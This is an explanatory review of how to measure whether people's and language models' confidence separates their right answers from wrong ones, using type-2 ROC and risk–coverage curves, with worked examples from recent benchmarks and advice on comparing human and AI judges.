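Higham (2011), in *Accuracy discrimination and type-2 signal detection theory*, compared the two methods, and Goldsmith replied in the same book, in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*. Both measure what a person knows by their accuracy when they must answer every question. Goldsmith also accepts that type-2 measures might be the best way to score how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They mainly disagree about how to tell whether someone's threshold has moved.

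Suppose a student reports every answer she rates at 60% or more. She then becomes more confident and rates every answer 20 points higher, but keeps the 60% threshold. She now reports more answers, both right and wrong, so her H2 and F2 rise along the same ROC curve. A type-2 measure of bias would indicate a more lenient threshold, while the profile would correctly indicate the same threshold and more overconfidence.

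Now suppose she feels exactly as before, but writes "80" where she used to write "60". She reports the same answers, so H2 and F2 stay the same. The type-2 measure correctly shows no change, but the profile would wrongly show a stricter threshold and more overconfidence.

Goldsmith thinks that real changes in confidence are the more common problem. Many memory experiments are designed to make people confident in false answers, and it is hard to think of a treatment that would change only the numbers people write down. He and Higham disagree about Higham's second experiment, in which some participants had received feedback on whether their answers were right. Their threshold appeared more lenient than the other participants' under the profile method. Higham thought they had merely started to use the rating scale differently. Goldsmith suggests that the feedback made them less confident, and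 that they then relaxed their threshold to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. Higham concedes that the results are ambiguous, and Goldsmith concedes that some of the data needed to test his explanation are missing.

Someone can set thresholds from a labelled sample without settling this dispute, but it matters for correcting a person's behaviour. An overconfident checker needs to learn how often she is wrong, while a lenient one needs to be told how serious errors are.

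The ROC curve's shape can test a theory of what people know, as it did with the exam questions. The profile method adds measures of over- and underconfidence and of what Goldsmith calls control sensitivity, which is how closely a person's decisions to report an answer follow her own ratings. Type-2 analysis assumes that they follow them closely. This is nearly true for university students, but Goldsmith cites studies that sometimes found a weaker link in older people, people with schizophrenia and people who had taken the sedative lorazepam. A checker with the same weakness might rate a verdict at 30% and still let it stand, so a curve drawn from her ratings would underestimate the errors she let through.

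## Benchmarks of model confidence

A model can answer thousands of questions and rate its confidence in each answer, so researchers can draw its whole curve rather than one point on it. Most benchmarks score a model's confidence in its own answers, and only a few very recent papers study models that judge other systems' outputs.

### Image classifiers

Galil and colleagues made the first and largest comparison, using 523 networks that others had already trained to label ImageNet photographs. They took the softmax response as the confidence signal. At 47% coverage, one vision transformer was right on 99% of the images it labelled, and at 80% coverage it was right on 95%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach either accuracy at any coverage. Of every 1,000 images, the transformer's 470 most confident labels include about 5 errors, and the next 330 include about 35.

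Only vision transformers could label more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy, and Galil and colleagues could not find out why. The amount of training data does not explain it, because some transformers trained on similar amounts did much worse. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, improved AUROC2 more than any other training method they compared, even when the imitated network's own confidence estimates were poor.

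They also found that temperature scaling, a standard fix for calibration, usually improved the ranking too. It divides all of a network's outputs by one constant before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the chosen label, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose a network gives one image probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for two labels, and another image 0.68 for one label and 0.08 for each of four others. A temperature of 1/2 squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.84 and 0.95, so the second image now ranks higher. This cannot happen when a language model states a single number for each answer, because rescaling those numbers keeps them in the same order.

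### Twenty language models

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) scored 20 language models with both AUROC2 and risk–coverage curves. Each model answered 524 items in six groups, including attention and social cognition. After answering each item, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. Combining the two choices gives a four-step confidence scale, from "withdraw, no bet" to "keep, bet".

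Cacioli first screened the models for usable confidence, partly by checking that their confidence correlated with being right. The 14 that passed had a mean AUROC2 of 0.624 and a mean accuracy of 91%. Cacioli acknowledges that passing the screen almost guarantees an AUROC2 above 0.5, but the difference between models that passed and those that failed remained when he screened on half the items and measured AUROC2 on the other half. The table shows eight of the 20 models, the last three of which failed the screen.

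| Model | Accuracy, all items | AUROC2 | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 0.717 | 96.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.1% | 0.657 | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 0.646 | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.7% | 0.617 | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 0.539 | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 79.6% | 0.565 | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.522 | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 0.031 | 81.7% |

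Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model when it had to answer every question, but Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate when each could drop a fifth of its answers. At 30% coverage, Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.7% accuracy, with two errors in 157 answers.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its yes-or-no probes are coarse. Among the 14 models, those that kept more of their answers had lower AUROC2. Cacioli attributes this to the probes, since a model that keeps nearly all its answers gives most of them the same confidence rating. AUROC2 also varied by type of item. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.965 on executive function and 0.485 on planning ahead, and all 14 models scored below 0.56 on at least one type.

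Ties also make some of the risk–coverage results doubtful. Qwen 80B Think kept 99% of its answers, with an accuracy of 92.6% and an AUROC2 of 0.518. Its reported accuracy at half coverage is 96.2%, which the conversion formulas turn into an H2 of 0.52 and an F2 of 0.26. Joining that point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.63, which is hard to reconcile with the reported AUROC2 if tied answers are accepted at random. The sorting may have left tied answers in their original order, with easier items first. For Sonnet 4.6, the accuracy at 80% coverage implies an area of about 0.73, close to the reported AUROC2.

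### DeepSeek-R1's reversed confidence

DeepSeek-R1's AUROC2 of 0.031 is much stranger than a value near 0.5. The model kept 95 answers (18.1%), of which only 24 (25.3%) were right, and withdrew 429, of which 423 (98.6%) were right. Accepting only the most confident tenth of its answers would give 11.3% accuracy.

Cacioli calls DeepSeek-R1's AUROC2 of 0.03 "catastrophic inversion" and treats it as a failure of the model's confidence. It seems more likely that the model interpreted the options differently from how Cacioli intended, or that the software recorded them the wrong way round. A model that couldn't tell its errors from its correct answers would score about 0.5, whereas reversing DeepSeek-R1's ratings would give 0.97, far above any other model in the study. If the inversion were real, the model would be identifying nearly all its errors and then keeping them.

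Two details do not fit a simple mix-up over "keep" and "withdraw". First, the keep-or-withdraw choice alone gives an AUROC2 of about 0.07, and adding the bets lowers it to 0.03, so the bets also tended to favour wrong answers. Second, the reversal was not uniform across the two groups of items, out of six, for which Cacioli reports DeepSeek-R1's AUROC2. The values were 0.504 and 0.000. Swapping the labels throughout should have put both below 0.5, unless the model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones in the first group.

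The four missing values suggest a third explanation. AUROC2 is undefined where a model makes no errors. If that is why they are missing, all 77 errors came from the other two groups. DeepSeek-R1 might then have withdrawn most answers in the easy groups and kept most in a hard one without judging individual answers, perhaps because of how the items were worded. Cacioli has published the data, so anyone can check the counts for each group. Rerunning the items with reworded probes would test for a misreading.

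Someone with a labelled sample would notice the reversal and accept the withdrawn answers instead, for a coverage of 82% and a selective risk of 1.4%. This strategy would be unreliable if the reversal depends on the wording of a prompt. Without a labelled sample, they would accept mostly errors.

### How the rating scale changes the result

A finer scale should produce fewer ties, but only if models use the extra values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up at least 78% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 had an average accuracy of 81% and an AUROC2 of 0.88, the highest of the six, while Qwen3-30B was lowest on both, at 68% and 0.74.

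For all six models and a seventh, smaller one, a 0–20 confidence scale gave higher sensitivity than a 0–100 scale, and a 0–5 scale gave the lowest. The models' accuracy hardly changed. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered sensitivity, because the models kept giving ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

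Dai and Wang call their measure meta-d′, but they calculate it by taking H2 and F2 at a single threshold, converting each to a position on a standard bell curve, and subtracting F2's position from H2's. This shortcut assumes equally wide bell curves for right and wrong answers. It gives GPT-5.2 a sensitivity of 1.92 on the 0–20 scale and 1.84 on the 0–100 scale. They set the threshold at 90% or 95% of the scale, and on a 0–5 scale only a rating of 5 passes either one. Some of the differences between scales may therefore come from where the threshold falls. Dai and Wang leave an analysis of the full type-2 ROC curve to future work.

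Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported AUROC2 of 0.79 also needs checking. The model gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right, barely more than its overall accuracy of 78%. If all the answers came from one pool, these figures would limit its AUROC2 to about 0.57, even with perfect ordering of the remaining answers. The figures are averages over three datasets, which need not behave like a single pool, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.79 is large.

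### Open-ended questions

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, instead of asking it for a rating. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) did this for four small open models on two sets of factual questions, using the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer as its confidence. The paper did not use meta-d′, because applying that measure to open questions means treating right and wrong as the two options. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. Dai and Wang's efficiency ratio has a similar problem, because both of its parts come from the stated confidence.

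Cacioli instead measured how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness disappears once its confidence is known:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy, in bits, of whether a verdict is right or wrong, and I is the mutual information, the average fall in that entropy from learning the confidence. The ten-verdict judge has six right and four wrong verdicts, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If its first six verdicts count as high confidence, that group has five right and one wrong, with an entropy of 0.65 bits, and the low-confidence group has one right and three wrong, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.71 bits. Learning the confidence therefore lowers the entropy by 0.26 bits, and dividing this by the original entropy gives an efficiency of 0.26.

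On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the four models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 |

Gemma-2 was the most accurate model when the models answered every question. When each gave only the half of its answers it was most confident in, Llama-3-8B-Instruct overtook it, with 82.8% accuracy against 80.1%. Ranking the models by efficiency gives the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained from dropping half their answers. But there are only four models, and AUROC2 also ranks them in that order, so efficiency added no information about their order in Cacioli's comparison. Efficiency would be more useful where accuracies differ more widely, since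 it accounts for how much uncertainty there was to remove.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. That result came largely from a marking error. The automatic marker often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected this, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, its AUROC2 fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and it dropped from first to third in efficiency. The rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and was zero on the other set.

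The marking error lowered Mistral's accuracy and raised its AUROC2, the same effect that Ding and colleagues' alterations had on their DenseNet. Even after the correction, 18.4% of the answers the marker rejects are right.

### Training models to know when they are right

These scores can improve with training. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a factual question and then, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their method makes many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scores each copy on its answers, and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. When a copy claims to know the answer, it earns 2 points if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When it says it does not know, it earns 1 point either way. A copy therefore cannot gain by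 deliberately giving wrong answers and then saying it does not know.

The continuous confidence signal was the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the second conversation. After training, AUROC2 was about 0.75 for all three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The middle size had started at 0.601. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.2% for the middle size and from 50.4% to 60.7% for the largest. It fell slightly for the smallest, from 42.9% to 41.9%, so the improvement in that model's confidence cannot be a side effect of better answers.

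Park and colleagues also tested whether the model had merely learned which questions look familiar. They taught the smallest model facts about invented events, then trained its confidence only on ordinary quiz questions. Its type-2 d′, the single-threshold measure Dai and Wang used, rose from 0.20 to 0.65 on the invented facts, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

They report how often each model said "yes" and how often it was then wrong, which are its coverage and selective risk:

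| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 35.7% | 18.2% | 54.5% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51.2% | 51.4% | 29.8% | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.95 |

The trained Qwen model has the highest sensitivity of all the models tested, but three in ten of the answers it labels as known are wrong. Sonnet 4.5 has slightly lower sensitivity, and fewer than one in twenty of the answers it labels as known are wrong.

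Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained a model directly to improve its risk–coverage curve. Their method pools 1,536 answers, ranks them by stated confidence, and gives each the weight that an error at that rank would have in the area under the curve (AURC). The model's reward is that weight if the answer is right and minus that weight if it is wrong. The plain AURC only penalises errors, so training on it would not teach the model to be more confident in right answers.

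They compared this with training for correctness alone and with training for both correctness and calibration, using the 7B version of Qwen2.5. On questions that require combining several facts, the results were:

| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
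| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| AURC | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The best-calibrated model was not the best at choosing which questions to answer. Luo and colleagues' method also did better at half coverage, so its advantage did not come only from the very low coverages that AURC weights most heavily. Accuracy at full coverage was similar for the three trained models, which suggests most of the gain came from better ranking.

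The gains were less useful on medical exam questions, which none of the models had trained on. All three trained models answered 57% to 59% of them correctly, and Luo and colleagues set a target of 75%. They chose each threshold on one half of the questions and tested it on the other. Their model got 30 of 38 right (78.9%) at a coverage of only 3%, a result compatible with a true accuracy of about 64% to 89%. The model trained for calibration got 13 of 18 right (72.2%). With so few answers, the test can't show which of the two would meet the target more reliably.

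### A model that makes no errors

A very accurate model poses a different problem for AUROC2. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote short invented cases in which a patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to depression. Five OpenAI models chose a diagnosis and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model judged 36 cases with a correct answer, presented in three formats, for a total of 108 trials:

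| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 0.873 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | undefined |

If a model gives no wrong verdicts, F2 is zero divided by zero, so the model has no type-2 ROC curve. Scores for models with nearly perfect accuracy are also fragile because they depend on few errors. The score for gpt-4.1-mini depends on four.

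The risk–coverage curve for gpt-5.5 is still defined. It shows zero risk at every coverage level, so AURC and AUGRC are both zero. The curve correctly supports accepting every verdict on these items, since a referral would add work without preventing any errors. The model's average confidence was only 79%, so a user who accepted nothing below 80% would have referred correct diagnoses unnecessarily.

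With no errors, any confidence signal, even a random one, would produce the same flat line, so the line does not show whether the model's confidence could identify errors. If the three formats of a case count as one observation, 36 correct cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model was less confident when evidence was weak or missing, which is encouraging, but Nazzal notes that harder cases are needed to test whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

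### Models that judge AI outputs

In mixed oversight, the type-1 task is to judge somebody else's answer, and a model that can tell when its own answers are right may not be able to tell when its judgments are right. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested six AI judges on four benchmarks with human labels. It compared two confidence signals, the margin by which the judge's output favoured its verdict and a score from a small program trained to read the judge's internal activity. The program's score gave a better area under the risk–coverage curve, but its advantage shrank as answer length alone became less predictive of the human labels. The program may therefore have relied partly on surface cues such as length, and its advantage might not carry over to outputs where length is uninformative.

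AI judges also mark the answers in many benchmarks of other models' confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) used the model gpt-oss-20b as a judge, and it agreed with human markers on 90% to 92% of answers. Most of its errors were rejections of correct answers. Cacioli's first marker also tended to reject correct answers, and its errors were enough to change the order of four models. Agreement of 90% may therefore be too low for comparing models whose AUROC2 values differ by a few hundredths, especially if the judge makes more errors on one model's style of answer.

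A judge that can abstain could leave doubtful cases for people to mark. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) takes this approach, setting the judge's threshold on human-labelled examples to limit the error rate among the verdicts it gives.

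## People and models measured on the same items

In Koriat and Goldsmith's study, students' confidence helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones on ordinary questions, but helped very little on deceptive ones. So if people are scored on one task and models on another, their scores can differ because of the tasks alone.

In an appendix, Galil and colleagues compare ImageNet classifiers with people in psychology experiments. People's AUROC2 tends to lie between 0.6 and 0.75, and is sometimes much lower, while the classifiers ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. They call the comparison "somewhat unfair", and it cannot show whether people or classifiers are better at judging their own answers. Classifiers scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10, so changing the photographs was enough to raise the score by about 0.08. Accuracy also limits the score. In the standard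 model of a two-option task, a judge who is right 69% of the time can't score above 0.66, however well it uses its evidence. The human figures were also converted from gammas, so tied ratings would have made them too high.

The same appendix cites an experiment in which students and algorithms did the same task, and reports that the algorithms ranked their answers far better than even the best of the students did. The task was schema matching, finding the columns in two databases that hold the same information, such as "qty" and "quantity". The average gamma between the students' confidence and their correctness was only 0.16, and they overestimated their accuracy by 26 percentage points. But the students and algorithms did not judge the same set of items. The databases had 142 and 46 columns, which makes 6,532 possible pairs, and each student chose which pairs to evaluate, about 50 on average.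 Some students also saw an algorithm's suggestions, so some of the human judgments depended on an algorithm's.

### Football, film awards and sketches

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same questions and asked both for confidence ratings. In the first study, 502 people in ten weekly groups predicted the winners of that week's American football games. In the second, 106 people picked the winners of nine Oscars from five nominees each. In the third, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. The chatbots made one set of football predictions a week and repeated the Oscars task 15 times and the sketch task 30 times.

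After each task, people and chatbots also estimated how many answers they had got right. The table gives these estimates as percentages. It gives AUROC2 both for all the answers from one kind of judge pooled together and as an average of the separate scores for each person or chatbot run. The last column is the AUGRC, calculated from the accuracy and the pooled AUROC2.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Own estimate | AUROC2, pooled | AUROC2, averaged | AUGRC |
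|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Football | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Football | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Oscars | People | 40.6% | 47.7% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Oscars | ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Oscars | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68.1% | 68.1% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Sketches | People | 61.9% | 64.4% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
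| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 62.5% | 80.4% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.7% | 72.0% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

People's pooled AUROC2 ranged from 0.52 on football to 0.79 on sketches. This difference of 0.27 is larger than the largest gap between people and a chatbot on any one task, 0.17. Differences between tasks could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Galil and colleagues' two ranges, even if people and machines did not differ.

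Neither people nor models were consistently better. On the Oscars, ChatGPT's confidence was more informative than people's. Gemini's was no more informative than people's, but its picks were the most accurate, which gave it the best AUGRC. On the sketches, Gemini's pooled AUROC2 was close to people's, but it named almost none of the drawings correctly, so a user would have had to reject nearly all its answers.

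Much miscalibration is easy to miss in average estimates, because overconfident and underconfident people cancel each other out. On football, people's average estimate was only two points below their accuracy, but the typical person's estimate was off by 15.7 points. The typical error was 9.4 points for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Bard. In the sketch task, Cash and colleagues also asked for an estimate before the main round. People's average error fell with experience from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT-4's rose from 1.47 to 3.67.

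One possible reason is that people can notice how easily an answer came to them. Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots almost certainly lack cues of this kind and have to rely on others, such as which kinds of question are usually hard. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the chatbots' scores are a poor guide to current models.

### How far the errors coincide

Cash and colleagues also compared how people and chatbots did on each of the 20 words in the sketching task, averaging over the five artists who drew each word. Words that people found hard were mostly hard for ChatGPT-4 too, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.88 for confidence and 0.91 for overconfidence, so both tended to be overconfident about the same words. Gemini's correlations with people were lower, at 0.52, 0.48 and 0.41 respectively.

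Routing depends on the difference between the two judges' chances of being right, h − m. If difficulty varied equally across words for people and for ChatGPT, a correlation of 0.87 means that this difference varied about half as much from word to word as difficulty did. The two were also almost equally accurate overall, so a manager would have gained little by assigning some words to people and others to ChatGPT. However, twenty words are a small sample, and averaging over artists hides any individual sketches that only one of the two could read.

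Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected judgments on many more items. They took 1,200 ImageNet photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, ovens and trucks, and distorted each at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 people labelled 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and at least six people judged every image. Five neural networks labelled the same images and gave a probability for each of the 16 labels. The researchers retrained the networks on noisy images to different degrees, which produced some versions that were worse than people and some that were better.

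On some images, all six people chose the correct label with high confidence, but at most one of the five networks was correct. On others, at least four networks were correct, while all six people had low confidence and at most one person was correct.

To measure the overlap on all the images, Steyvers and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each judge gives every possible label a hidden score, and the true label tends to score highest. The model estimates the correlation between two judges' scores once the true label is known. This correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. If accuracy stays the same, a lower correlation means that the second judge adds more new information. The correlation is not the share of errors that two judges have in common.

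Their formulas show how much more a network adds than a second person. A judge's sensitivity is the average gap between its scores for true and false labels, in standard deviations. Optimally combining two equally sensitive judges multiplies that sensitivity by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their scores. Adding a second person therefore improves sensitivity by 8% if ρ = 0.7, while adding a network improves it by 20% if ρ = 0.4.

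The advantage disappears if one judge is much weaker than the other. With the same correlations as before, and a correlation of 0.7 between two networks, the formulas imply that a person paired with a network beats both two people and two networks only if the network's sensitivity is between about 79% and 127% of the person's. AlexNet, the oldest of the five networks, was sometimes so inaccurate that two people did better than a person paired with AlexNet.

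People's confidence ratings helped even though they had only three levels. When the combination already used the network's probabilities and a correction for each side's typical mistakes, adding the ratings raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1 percentage point, depending on the noise. When it used only the network's label and the same correction, the gain was 1 to 2.7 points. Steyvers and colleagues don't report AUROC2 for either side in their main text, but they have published the data, so other researchers can draw both curves.

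The correlation of 0.4 is consistent with the 0.87 from the sketches, because 0.4 is for one person and one network, while 0.87 is for averages over many people. Averaging removes each person's random slips and leaves only the difficulty they share. The 0.4 is informative because Steyvers and colleagues also give the correlation between two people. A study that reports averages could provide a similar comparison by correlating one half of its human sample with the other.

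*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same model to language models. It derives a language model's confidence in each possible answer from perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under that language model. People rate their confidence on the same test cases, and the paper again estimates the correlation between people and the language model from the data.

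### Setting up a fair comparison

Both judges should see the same items with the same supporting information, and choose from the same answers. Even careful studies depart from this in small ways. Cash and colleagues showed people each football team's earlier results next to the game, but gave the chatbots those results in an uploaded spreadsheet. The answer format should also match, with both judges typing their answers or both picking from options, because picking from options allows more lucky guesses, which lower AUROC2.

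The reference labels should come from neither judge. This is easy to arrange for football results, but harder for the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. If nurses' opinions determine which sentences count as accurate, a human judge who is also a nurse may share the errors in those labels and so appear more accurate than she is. Neither judge should see the other's verdict before giving its own.

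The confidence scale should have enough steps for both people and models. A scale from 0 to 20 is a reasonable choice, since people can use it and Dai and Wang found that language models were more sensitive on it than on a scale from 0 to 100. If the AI's confidence is a continuous score from inside a network, researchers can repeat the analysis after rounding it to the human scale. Steyvers and colleagues did this for their correlations and found the same pattern. The same rule for ties should apply to both judges. The simplest is to count a tied pair as one half in AUROC2 and to accept tied verdicts in random order when drawing the risk–coverage curve.

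With only two possible answers, the confidence scale should start at 50%, as it did in the football study, because a judge that thinks its verdict is probably wrong should change it. Servajean and Servajean found that when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 gave their lowest confidence rating to a judgment about sentiment, they were right less than half the time. Reversing those verdicts would have made them more accurate, but they made up less than 2% of the total.

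Researchers also need a rule for items that a judge says it cannot assess. ChatGPT refused to read the football spreadsheet in the last week, so it made 134 predictions while Bard made 150. Cash and colleagues left that week out for ChatGPT and checked that leaving it out for everyone gave similar results. For mixed oversight, it would be better to treat a refusal as a withheld verdict, so that ChatGPT's risk–coverage curve would stop at 89% coverage. Deleting refusals would reward a judge for refusing the hardest items. Researchers could instead require a guess and record it at the lowest confidence.

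### One curve per person

Suppose two people each judge ten items and get five right. The first gives 60% confidence to her right verdicts and 50% to her wrong ones. The second gives 100% and 90%. Each has an AUROC2 of 1, because each is always more confident when right than when wrong. If we pool their verdicts, AUROC2 falls to 0.75 because her right verdicts rank below his wrong ones.

Pooling can also make confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is for any one person. Suppose one person gets nine of ten right and rates everything 90%, while another gets five of ten right and rates everything 60%. Each has an AUROC2 of 0.5 because their ratings never vary, but the pooled figure is 0.74 because the more confident person is more accurate. That is useful for choosing between people but not for choosing among one person's verdicts.

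The usual solution is to draw each person's curve first and then average across people, taking the mean H2 at each value of F2 for the type-2 ROC curve and the mean risk at each coverage for the risk–coverage curve. The pooled curve is still right for a manager who intends to set a single threshold for the whole staff, because it shows what that threshold would achieve.

For the sketches, Cash and colleagues found that people's AUROC2 was significantly higher than ChatGPT-4's when people and runs were scored separately, but not when their answers were pooled. Pooling lowered people's AUROC2 from 0.83 to 0.79 but ChatGPT-4's only from 0.77 to 0.76, presumably because 164 people differ more in how they use a scale than 30 runs of one model do.

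Scoring each person separately can also mislead when each answers few questions. On football, people's AUROC2 was 0.52 when their answers were pooled and 0.62 when their individual scores were averaged, but the second figure may be an artefact. Cash and colleagues used the R package pROC, which by default checks whether higher scores tend to go with right or wrong answers in each dataset and draws the curve in that direction. If they kept this setting, a person who happened to be more confident when wrong would usually have scored above 0.5 instead of below it. People predicted about 15 games each and got about nine right. In samples of this size, confidence unrelated to accuracy would average about 0.62 under that setting, almost exactly the figure reported for people and for both chatbots. People's individual scores also varied less than chance alone would produce with a fixed direction,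 with a standard deviation of 0.11 rather than about 0.15. Researchers should therefore fix the direction in advance, so that higher confidence always counts as predicting a right answer.

AUROC2 is undefined for a person or model whose verdicts are all right or all wrong. This happened in 11 of Gemini's 30 runs on the sketches, which Cash and colleagues had to exclude from the average. One way to avoid this is to compare each person's right verdicts only with their own wrong ones, then pool these pairs across people. Each person then counts in proportion to their number of pairs, so someone with no pairs contributes nothing.

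### Resampling by item

ChatGPT's AUROC2 on the Oscars was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.83. The interval treats its 135 predictions as separate observations, but they concern only nine awards. If ChatGPT had given the same nine answers with the same confidence in all 15 runs, the extra 126 predictions would have added no information. Gemini came fairly close to this, since its score had a standard deviation of 0.64 awards between runs, compared with about 1.4 for independent predictions of the same accuracy. Different winners in a few categories could have changed the ranking of the judges.

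The human results have the same weakness. People made 7,472 football predictions with confidence ratings, but these covered only 150 games, and a surprise result counts as an error for almost everyone who predicted that game.

Resampling by item gives a more honest interval. It works as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some items will appear twice and others not at all.
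2. For each item drawn, keep every verdict and rating on it from both judges.
3. Recalculate each judge's scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling items with both judges' verdicts kept together preserves the correlation between their scores, which arises because a sample with many hard items tends to lower both. Suppose each AUROC2 has a standard error of 0.03. If the two vary independently, the standard error of their difference is 0.042. If their correlation is 0.5, it is 0.03, so a smaller difference is detectable with the same data. Resampling each judge separately would ignore this correlation.

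A confidence interval from resampled items describes how the same people would do on new items. To learn how other people would do, researchers need to resample the people as well. For a chatbot, they should at least repeat the test with different wordings of the prompt.

In very large studies, by contrast, even negligible differences can be statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean ran 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each task, so they defined a range of differences too small to matter in practice and counted only differences outside it. In mixed oversight, the range could be based on the smallest difference that would change which items go to people and which go to models.

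### What to report

The report of a comparison should include each judge's accuracy, type-2 ROC curve and risk–coverage curve. It should also include a joint table, because separate curves do not show which judge is right when the other is wrong. The table has one row for each combination of confidence levels and counts four outcomes. This is one that fits the earlier example of 100 items, in the case where the person's difficulties are spread evenly over the AI's confident and unsure items:

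| AI's confidence | Person's confidence | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Confident | 34 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Confident | Unsure | 23 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsure | Confident | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table has enough data to redraw both judges' curves at these confidence levels. The AI is right on 88 items and the person on 75. Both are wrong on three, as expected if their errors were unrelated, since 12% of 25% is 3%. A routing rule can get at most 97 items right, because it can only choose between the two judges' answers and neither is right on the other three.

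The net gain from referring a group of items to the person is the number that only the person gets right minus the number that only the AI gets right. Referring the AI's 20 unsure items gains six correct verdicts and loses three, which brings the total correct to 91. Referring its 80 confident items would gain three and lose 19.

With 20 confidence levels for each judge, the table would have 400 rows, most of them nearly empty. Researchers should merge the levels into a few groups before they look at the results, and publish the item-by-item data so that others can group the levels differently. If several people judge each item, each person's verdict is a separate entry, and resampling keeps all the entries for an item together.

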